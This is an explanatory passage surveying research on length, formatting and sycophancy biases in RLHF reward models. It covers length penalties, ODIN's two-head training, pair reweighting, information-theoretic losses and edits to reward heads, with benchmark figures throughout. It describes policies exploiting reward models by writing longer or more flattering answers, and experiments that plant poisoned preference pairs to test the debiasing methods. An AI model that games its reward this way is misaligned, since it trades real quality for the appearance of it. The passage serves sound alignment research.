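The reward models had learned a strong preference for length from a mild imbalance in the data. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer is right for only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between score and length was 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. The researchers tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs. The confident predictions tended to favor the longer response, including the great majority of those that were wrong. The models seem to have learned this preference from a small set of easy pairs.

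### Penalties and balanced data

The simplest remedy is to penalize length in the finished score. Singhal and colleagues added $(1 - \mathrm{len}(y)/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the average response shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but the simulated judge preferred the penalized policy's responses to the standard policy's in only 44% of comparisons. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still uses a plain length penalty as a baseline, set at 0.001 points per character.

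Another remedy is to balance the training pairs by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much longer or shorter the chosen response was than the rejected one, then discarded pairs until the groups were symmetrical. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus.

| Dataset | Accuracy of "longer wins" | Standard: accuracy and length correlation | Balanced: accuracy and length correlation |
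|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 |

Balancing worked well on Stack. The policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, so equal numbers of long and short winners do not guarantee that rewards will be independent of length. Balancing also discards data, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

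Developers still use both ideas, sometimes together. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its pairs by length and adds a term proportional to length to the reward model's training loss. Unlike a penalty on the finished score, this term changes what the network learns.

### A small model that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts, a technique in which two models make a joint prediction during training. The main expert was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and the researchers added random noise to its token embeddings (the vectors that represent words). The noise obscures a response's meaning but doesn't change its length. They multiplied the two experts' outputs, which is equivalent to adding them on a logarithmic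 scale, and trained both experts on the combination. They then discarded the smaller expert and ran reinforcement learning with the main one alone.

A short calculation shows why this could work. Suppose two scores are added inside a Bradley-Terry loss, and let $\Delta$ be the combined score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The size of the loss gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which determines how strongly a pair changes the scores. If the main expert is used alone and scores both responses equally, the gradient size is 0.5. If a helper then adds 2 points to the longer response, the gradient size falls to 0.12 when the longer response was chosen and rises to 0.88 when the shorter one was, so the main expert learns mostly from pairs where the shorter response was chosen.

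The method modestly reduced length bias. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA. In one set of runs, reinforcement learning lengthened responses by 34% with the standard reward model and by 14% with the modified one. Human annotators gave the policy trained with the modified model a 57% win rate against the one trained with the standard model, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't eliminate the bias.

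The loss has no term for length. The bias-only expert is supposed to learn length because it is small and its input is noisy, but it could learn other things as well. In the ablation tests, it was right on about 66.7% of test pairs, and the main expert was right on 67% to 67.5%. With that accuracy, the bias-only expert had probably learned a good deal about quality too, and the main expert was under less pressure to learn whatever the bias-only expert already explained.

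### ODIN's two heads

Length can be counted directly, so a second model doesn't have to learn to detect it. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the length of each response into the training loss and replaces the second model with a second reward head.

The network turns a prompt and response into a vector $h(x,y)$, as in any reward model. Two linear heads then read that vector:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\, h(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\, h(x,y)$$

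The quality head $r^Q$ is the one that developers will keep, and the length head $r^L$ is there to be thrown away. During training, their sum has to predict the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^+) + r^L(x,y^+) - r^Q(x,y^-) - r^L(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the score split in two. By itself it gives no reason for length to end up in one head and quality in the other, so a further loss sorts them:

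$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \mathrm{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, computed over all the responses in a training batch. The first term raises the loss when the quality head's output correlates with length, whether positively or negatively. The second lowers the loss when the length head's output correlates positively with length. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's output has a correlation of 1 with length and the quality head's output has a correlation of 0.

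The orthogonality loss pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards a right angle:

$$\mathcal{L}^O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

Making the two heads' weights orthogonal is meant to get the network to store length and quality along separate directions of $h$. The correlation loss is still necessary because orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$, the covariance of the two scores is $W_Q \Sigma W_L^{\top}$, which orthogonal weights make zero only in special cases, such as when all the components of $h$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

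Shrinking $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both extra losses. The quality head would give every response the same score, which is uncorrelated with length, and the product $W_Q W_L^{\top}$ would also be zero. The length head could then do all the ranking, and the quality head, which is the one developers keep, would be useless. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalisation, which separates the direction of a weight vector from its size. They apply it to both heads before computing the scores and losses, so training has to find a suitable direction for each head and can't satisfy the losses by shrinking the weights.

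The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^R + \lambda_L\big(\mathcal{L}^L_{\text{chosen}} + \mathcal{L}^L_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^O$$

with both weights set to 1. The correlation loss applies to the chosen responses in a batch and, separately, to the rejected ones. After training, the developers drop the length head and use $r^Q$ alone as the reward, at the running cost of an ordinary reward model.

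### Why a penalty on the finished score does less

If the length head ends up as a linear function of length, dropping it is much like subtracting a length penalty. The main difference is when the correction happens. ODIN trains the length head alongside the quality head, so the length head can account for the easy pairs and leave the quality head to learn from the others. Shen and colleagues' small expert is meant to do much the same. A penalty is applied after the reward model has already learned to rely on length, and subtracting points can't teach the model what it didn't learn about content.

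A penalty of $\alpha$ points per token also has only one slope. To remove the correlation, that slope must be

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \mathrm{len})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{len})}$$

and both quantities change as the policy's responses change during training. Chen and colleagues therefore treated $\alpha$ as a setting to tune.

Even with the right slope, a linear correction doesn't fully remove a curved length bias. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to a response of 100 tokens, 2 points at 200 tokens, and 2 points at 300. The slope that removes the correlation is 0.005 points per token, and subtracting it leaves length bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The correlation is now zero, but a policy still gains by going from 100 tokens to 200, and is penalized for going on to 300 even when the extra 100 tokens are useful.

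The same criticism applies to ODIN's loss, because the Pearson correlation also detects only straight-line relationships. But in the experiments, the quality head's rank correlations with length also vanished. Rank correlations compare the order of the scores with the order of the lengths, so they also detect curved relationships in which the score consistently rises or consistently falls with length.

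### How ODIN performed

Chen and colleagues started both the reward model and the policy from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2. They trained the reward models on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and used 7,494 prompts for reinforcement learning. The table gives results on held-out pairs, and the chosen response is the longer one in 66% of them.

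| Reward model | Accuracy | Kendall rank correlation with length | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 0.42 | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, no orthogonality loss | 70.1% | −0.04 | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Full ODIN | 69.2% | 0.01 | 82.4% | 45.4% |

A Kendall correlation of 0.42 means that the longer of two random responses gets the higher score about 71% of the time. ODIN reduced this to about 50% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The correlation loss caused most of the reduction from 71% to 50%. The orthogonality loss caused the drop in accuracy, but it also led to better policies.

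To compare policies, the researchers had GPT-4 judge their answers to 300 open-ended prompts against Vicuna's own answers, in both orders. They defined a win score as

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

so that 50 means parity with Vicuna. GPT-4 has a weakness for long answers, and a policy could raise its win score just by writing more. Chen and colleagues therefore trained many policies with different settings, plotted win score against average length, and compared the best score that each method reached at each length.

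ODIN's policies had the higher curve wherever responses averaged 210 tokens or more (Vicuna's average is 220), both with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and with ReMax, a simpler one. The comparison was demanding because the policies trained on the standard reward model were tuned with reward clipping, length penalties and a wider search over settings, but it did not include Shen and colleagues' method. In one example, a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens. A policy trained with the standard reward model and a length penalty used 69, repeating the correction and offering further help.

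In the human study, eight college students compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the standard reward model plus a length penalty. The researchers matched the policies for average length at three levels, close to those of Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and another open model. The students preferred ODIN's responses at every level, and by a wider margin at longer lengths. Each level used only 60 prompts. The guidelines asked raters to value brevity, but this is unlikely to explain the result because the average lengths were matched.

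### Zero correlation and a 37-point gap

The last two columns of the table suggest that ODIN removed less of the length bias than the correlations imply. The standard reward model was 47.5 percentage points more accurate when the response people preferred was the longer one. ODIN reduced that gap to 37 points. When people had preferred the shorter response, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more than half the time.

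The standard reward model scores the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs (0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × 0.607, from the same figures). ODIN does so in about 73%, even though its score has no measurable correlation with length. The annotators preferred the longer response in 66%.

This is possible because the correlation and the accuracies compare different things. A correlation over a batch mixes responses to many prompts, while a preference is always between two responses to the same prompt. Consider these invented scores:

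| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick factual question | 50 | 2.00 |
| Quick factual question | 100 | 3.00 |
| Request for an essay | 250 | 1.75 |
| Request for an essay | 300 | 2.75 |

The correlation between length and score across the four responses is zero. Yet for each prompt, the longer response scores one point higher, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. ODIN's training loss allows this pattern because it pools the chosen responses to many prompts, separately pools the rejected ones, and never compares the two responses in a pair. A policy, however, improves by finding the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

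In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a correction published by Huang and colleagues in 2025. That method uses locally weighted regression to fit a flexible curve to the average score at each length, then subtracts the curve from the finished scores, so it can handle curved biases that a fixed penalty can't. Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each of which scored 64 responses to every prompt. When they pooled the responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts (a set of general instructions), the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation became negative for the four more recent reward models. On grade-school mathematics, where a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, correcting one of the models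 lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

ODIN's remaining gap could also have a cause other than length bias. If longer responses in the test set really are better on the whole, pairs in which the shorter one won are more likely to be close calls or labelling errors, and any reward model would do worse on them. The published figures can't show how much of the 37-point gap is leftover bias and how much comes from longer responses being better. Measuring the correlation between score and length among several responses to each prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did, would at least show whether ODIN's score still rises with length in the comparisons that matter.

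### When a longer answer is a better one

That ambiguity leads to the main objection to all these methods, which is that some answers need length. A recipe needs quantities, and a proof needs its steps. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a length correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, but they question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero. People often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and users sometimes explicitly ask for a long answer.

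Removing the correlation also removes this earned part. Suppose a typical response contains two useful facts per 100 tokens, and quality is the number of facts. A 100-token response with three facts has one more than its length predicts, so its corrected score is one. A 300-token response with six facts has as many as its length predicts, so its corrected score is zero. The short response ranks first, although the long one contains twice as many facts. The corrected score is closer to a measure of information per word than of total information, which suits a reader in a hurry but not one who needs all six facts.

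Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response, and divide the factors into those that depend on a spurious attribute, such as length, and those that do not. They prove that a learning method can recover the independent factors if the attribute has enough influence on all the dependent ones. A reward model trained only on the independent factors would give a response the same score if only its length changed. But the amount of detail in a response depends on its length, so the method discards it with the other dependent factors, and people may still care about some of what it discards.

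A second theorem in the same paper does not require naming the spurious attribute. It uses several annotators and keeps the factors that all of them rely on, so length counts as legitimate if every annotator rewards it and as spurious if only some do. This is a reasonable way to decide which factors to reward, but it fails when all the annotators share a bias.

One reply to the objection is that a correction can be partial. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that correcting a bias can make responses worse. The correction may just be too large, in which case reducing it solves the problem, or the cue may carry real information about quality. In the second case, a correction of any strength removes some of that information, and rescaling it generally can't repair this. Length is plainly informative for some prompts, so a smaller length penalty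 limits the damage but also leaves more of the bias in place.

ODIN has a better defence, because it constrains the correlation between reward and length only over a whole batch. The quality head can therefore reward length when a prompt calls for an essay, as long as it penalises length elsewhere, although the same looseness lets some bias through. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the quality head adjusts to the prompt in this way, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that it kept most of what their annotators valued. A flexible curve like Huang and colleagues' cannot adjust to the prompt, because it subtracts the same amount from every response of a given length.

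### Reward models that now favour short wrong answers

Some widely used reward models already overcorrect for length. Fein and colleagues had a Llama model answer grade-school mathematics problems with wrong answers (184 words on average), concise correct answers (171 words) and verbose versions of the correct answers (477 words). A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

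| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers verbose correct answer to wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The oldest of the five reward models favors longer answers. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it picks the correct answer most of the time once that answer is padded. The four newer models favor shorter answers. With AllenAI's model, the wrong answer won in 19% of cases before the correct answer was padded and in 44% after. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. A reward model for mathematics should not prefer a wrong answer because it is brief, although marking down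 a 477-word solution to a school problem is defensible in itself, and the rewriting may have introduced some mistakes.

The same four reward models still tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broad test set, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Adding a length penalty would make the errors in mathematics worse, but a developer who looked only at those correlations might add one, thinking that the models still overvalue length.

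Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty by training a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that already gave lower scores to verbose correct answers. They subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence that the policy expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, training changed neither figure. The researchers attribute these effects to the penalty discouraging hedging. Phrases that express doubt add tokens, and reward models tend to give them lower scores anyway, so a policy that drops them reduces its penalty and also scores higher.

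## Can other biases be removed without a separate head for each?

ODIN gives length its own reward head, which works because a program can count the tokens in a response. Extending the method to another bias means naming it, measuring it in every training response, adding a loss term with a weight to tune, and training the reward model again. A program can count bold type just as easily, but it can't easily measure flattery, unearned confidence or invented legal authority, and nobody has a complete list of such biases. Fein and colleagues found length bias in both directions across five reward models, and the same models also responded to hedging, the order of the options in a question, agreement with the user, and which language model a response resembled. The alternatives to adding heads change the preference pairs, the training loss or the finished reward model.

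### What RM-Bench's Hard split measures

Much of this work reports accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe its construction in *Patterning in Practice*. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

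| Split | Style of the better response | Accuracy of a judge that sees only style | Accuracy of a standard 9-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Richer than the worse response | 100% | 87.6% |
| Normal | Same as the worse response | 50% | 70.6% |
| Hard | Plainer than the worse response | 0% | 42.4% |

A model that judged only content would be about equally accurate on all three splits. The standard model does worse than chance on the Hard split, so style often outweighs correctness in its scores.

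A higher Hard score is not enough to show that a repair worked, because a reward model that penalized rich formatting would get one too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that subtracting Huang and colleagues' length curve from the scores of FsfairX, a widely used reward model, raised Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but cut Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the bias had reversed. Normal accuracy, where style can't help or hurt, fell from 75.7% to 74.1%.

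### Changing the training pairs

Researchers can reduce a reward model's reliance on a cue without identifying the cue by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. Tianqi Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with RRM (robust reward model training). For a question about tax, for example, they add a pair in which the chosen response answers the question and the rejected one answers a question about gardening. They also add pairs in which both responses come from other prompts, and treat these as ties.

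Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs. If the borrowed response won under its own prompt, it is about equally likely to be longer or shorter than the response it is now paired with, so the longer response wins about half of the added pairs. With one added pair for every original, the longer response wins only 55% of all pairs. The added pairs also weaken the link between winning and bold type, exclamation marks or any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt.

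Adding pairs in which the rejected response is borrowed from another prompt does not help with cues that depend on the prompt. A response that flatters the user's opinion about tax is still a better answer to a tax question than borrowed advice on roses, so the added pair does not discourage flattery. Borrowed responses are also easy to reject, because a reward model can learn to do so from the topic alone.

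In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five existing reward models with a version of RRM. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.8% on RM-Bench's Hard split. On Chatbot Arena pairs where style conflicts with people's choice, it rose from 32.8% to 37.6%, though one of the five models got slightly worse. These figures only measure accuracy on pairs of responses, while the original RRM work also trained policies on the repaired model's preferences.

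Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses counterfactual rewrites instead of borrowed responses. A language model identifies the qualities that make an answer to the prompt good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse while changing little else. Other pairs differ mainly in incidental features, and the reward model is trained to treat them as ties. Developers don't have to list the spurious cues, but they rely on the rewriting model to change only the intended quality. If its degraded answers also tend to be shorter or blander, the reward model learns a new spurious cue from the pairs.

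Biases can also be discovered automatically. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two scored responses and propose what the reward model was rewarding. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the low-scoring response and removing it from the high-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, both scores moved in the predicted direction for 48% of the proposals from their best explainer, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o. Somebody still has to decide which of the discovered behaviours count as biases. The researchers selected those that seemed unrelated to quality, wrote them into rejected responses, and fine-tuned the reward model on the resulting pairs. They report better accuracy on two benchmarks of reward-model bias, which again test the model only on pairs of responses.

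### Weighting each pair by its measured effect

Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives each existing pair a weight based on the pair's estimated effect on a benchmark. It does not add or rewrite any pairs.

The researchers first trained an ordinary reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on a public preference dataset. They then sampled slightly altered copies of its parameters that still fitted the data well. Across these copies, the loss on any one training pair varies, and so does the loss on each RM-Bench split. If the two tend to fall together, more weight on that pair should lower the loss on that split. The "susceptibility" of split $i$ to pair $j$ expresses this as a covariance:

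$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair, and $L$ the average loss over the training data. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the split's loss.

The next step runs this in reverse. Wang and colleagues specified the change they wanted, $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, which means a higher loss on Easy, a somewhat lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. The weight of each pair is then

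$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix, which finds the smallest reweighting that should produce the change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs. In a finer version, they set separate targets for five categories of prompt.

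| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, one target per split | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, targets for each category | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The simpler version gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. The reward model relied less on style, but it was no better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones when the styles matched. The effect also varied by subject. Easy and Hard accuracy both ended at about 66% in chat, and neither changed in code.

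The largest side effect was a drop in Easy accuracy, from 96% to 52%, on prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could trace much of the drop to 2,112 pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, largely because the winner was so much longer, but the longer response was better because it answered the question. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, about two-thirds of the loss disappeared and the gain on Hard remained.

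RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, which makes the result look better than it is. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither benchmark was fully held out. They did not train a policy against the repaired model. Patterning requires a benchmark that exposes the bias, though not a formula that measures it. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Some of that computation can be reused across models, because the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, though by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

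### Changing the loss

Information-theoretic methods try to stop the reward model from encoding a bias. They use mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships that ODIN's Pearson correlation can miss.

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues published in 2024, applied an older idea called the information bottleneck. If $x$ is the input, $h$ the network's internal representation and $y$ the preference label, training minimises

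$$I(x;h) - \lambda\, I(h;y)$$

The first term pushes the network to discard information about the input, and the second rewards it for keeping whatever predicts the label. Neither term requires the designer to specify which biases to remove. But length does predict the label in most preference data, so the second term encourages the network to keep information about length.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore target the bias explicitly. Their method, DIR, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds a small classifier $q$. For each pair, the classifier receives the difference $\Delta h$ between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and guesses a label $b$, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. The added penalty, over a batch of $B$ pairs, is an estimate of the mutual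 information between $\Delta h$ and $b$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

The first logarithm measures how well the classifier predicts the pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 90%, the penalty is −0.11 − (−1.20), or about 1.10, and it falls to zero if the classifier can do no better than 50%. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier does worse. Because the label compares the two responses in a pair, DIR also avoids the pooling across prompts that left ODIN with some of its length bias.

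The researchers tested formatting bias by adding a small number of false preference pairs to a set of 71,600. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a response in bold was marked as better than the identical response without it, and in 1.4%, a version laid out as a list was marked as better. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold type in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists in 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench, an older general test set, fell by 5 points in one category and rose by 6.5 to 9 points in the other three. The test favours DIR because the false pairs differed only in format and the researchers knew which cue they had planted.

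Li and colleagues tested for sycophancy in a similar way. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training data, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added it to rejected responses in the test set. The standard reward model ranked 82.6% of these pairs correctly, InfoRM 87.2% and DIR 88.6%. InfoRM achieved most of DIR's improvement without any label for the planted phrase.

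The format and sycophancy results are pair accuracies, but for length the researchers also trained policies with PPO. DIR reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench only from 0.53 to 0.47. Even so, the resulting Llama policy wrote shorter answers than the baseline (679 tokens against 754) and won 54.3% of comparisons with it, judged by another language model. Its average over nine capability tests was 66.2, against 62.8 for the baseline, but about three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA. With a different starting policy, the average rose by a similar amount and the gain was spread more widely across the tests.

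DIR still has the scaling problem, because each bias needs its own label and classifier. When Li and colleagues penalised length and sycophancy together, accuracy on the pairs with the flattering sentence fell from 88.6% to 84.4%, less than 2 points above the standard model. But the combination helped on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.9% on Hard and from 72.8% to 75.1% on Normal, and fell only about a point on Easy.

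### Removing a direction from the reward head

Editing a finished reward model is much cheaper than training a new one. The score is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$, where $w$ holds the weights of the reward head. If a bias corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of representations, the edit is

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(v\cdot w)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of $w$ along $v$, so moving a response along $v$ no longer changes its score. Fein and colleagues remove the direction from $h$ instead, which gives the same scores.

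Suppose a representation has just two numbers, correctness and polish, and the reward head is $w = (2, 1)$. A wrong but polished response at (0, 3) scores 3, while a correct but plain one at (1, 0) scores 2. If the bias direction is pure polish, $v = (0, 1)$, removing it from the head leaves (2, 0), so only correctness affects the score.

In practice, developers estimate $v$ from examples. If the polished examples were also more often correct, the estimate might be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $v \cdot w = 2$, and the edited head is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

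| Response | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Correct, polished (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, plain (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, polished (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | −1.8 |

Removing the overlapping direction cuts the weight on correctness by more than half and makes the weight on polish negative. A correct, polished response now scores lower than a wrong, plain one. If $v$ pointed the same way as $w$, the edit would reduce every response's score to zero.

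The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. For length, Fein and colleagues computed $v$ by averaging the representations of verbose correct answers and subtracting the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. Because all the answers were correct, correctness should mostly cancel out.

### Edits to several biases at once

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes several directions together. It also introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs that cover 13 patterns of reward hacking. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised good answers to questions in law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as fake authority or a missing caveat, and kept the length almost unchanged. The other pairs come from an existing test of instruction following.

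Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs on average, but results on some patterns were much worse. When the flawed response had lost its caveats, GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, chose the good response only 21% of the time.

For each reward model, HARVE takes the three or four professional categories with the lowest accuracy and keeps the training pairs that fooled the model. In each category, it averages the difference between the flawed and good representations. It then removes all of these directions from the reward head. The flawed responses really are worse, so the directions mix the misleading cue with a real difference in quality, and the strength $\alpha$ is important. For any removed direction $v$,

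$$w'\cdot v = (1-\alpha)\; w\cdot v$$

On the pairs that fooled the model, the flawed response scored higher on average. Removing the direction completely (a strength of 1) reduces that average lead to zero, and a strength of 1.25 turns a lead of 1 point into a deficit of 0.25. The researchers chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5, so HARVE makes the reward model give these patterns lower scores instead of just ignoring them.

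HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted categories for all eight reward models, and by more than fine-tuning on the same examples did. The average gain is 21 points according to the paper's text, but 24 when calculated from its main table. On untargeted categories, accuracy fell for three models, by at most 2 points. In the main table, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose by about 5 points on average, with half of that gain coming from a single model. Some abilities got worse, such as GRM's accuracy in mathematics, which dropped from 36% to 29% while its accuracy on Hard chat pairs rose from 32% to 64%. All of these results measure pair accuracy, and the researchers had used RM-Bench to help choose the strengths.

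BiasReducer, from an overlapping group, selects its edits for each new dataset. Liu and colleagues first trained an encoder whose outputs track named attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each attribute they prepared an edit to the reward head, made as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs too much. Given a new set of responses, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and how much each edit would change the scores, which requires no preference labels. Across five reward models, combining the top edits raised accuracy on the Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%, about 4 points more than RRM achieved in the same study.

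The researchers also trained two policies against one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, before and after editing, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

| Policy | Trained against | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Not yet trained | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not yet trained | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
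| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies became less wordy and less sycophantic, and one also improved in quality. This is better evidence than pair accuracy, although RM-Mistral-7B gained more from editing than the other reward models on two of the three benchmarks. The final scores don't show whether the edit delays the collapse that comes with longer training. Edits chosen at the start of training may also be unsuited to the responses the policy writes later.

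### Edits inside the network

Other methods intervene before the reward head, where a cue may be easier to isolate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 responses in Markdown with plain-text copies of the same words and found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting. One of them is active on the asterisks that mark bold type. Most formatting-related features lie in the first few layers. SteerRM sets the ten features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

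Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split and fell by 5.1 on Easy, while Normal changed by about a point. Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the activations. For one Skywork model, this raised Hard accuracy from 47% to 82% but lowered Easy from 89% to 21% and Normal from 75% to 54%. They attribute the drops to overlap between format and content in that average. Unlike a projection, this edit subtracts the same amount from every response, formatted or not, which may also explain some of the drops.

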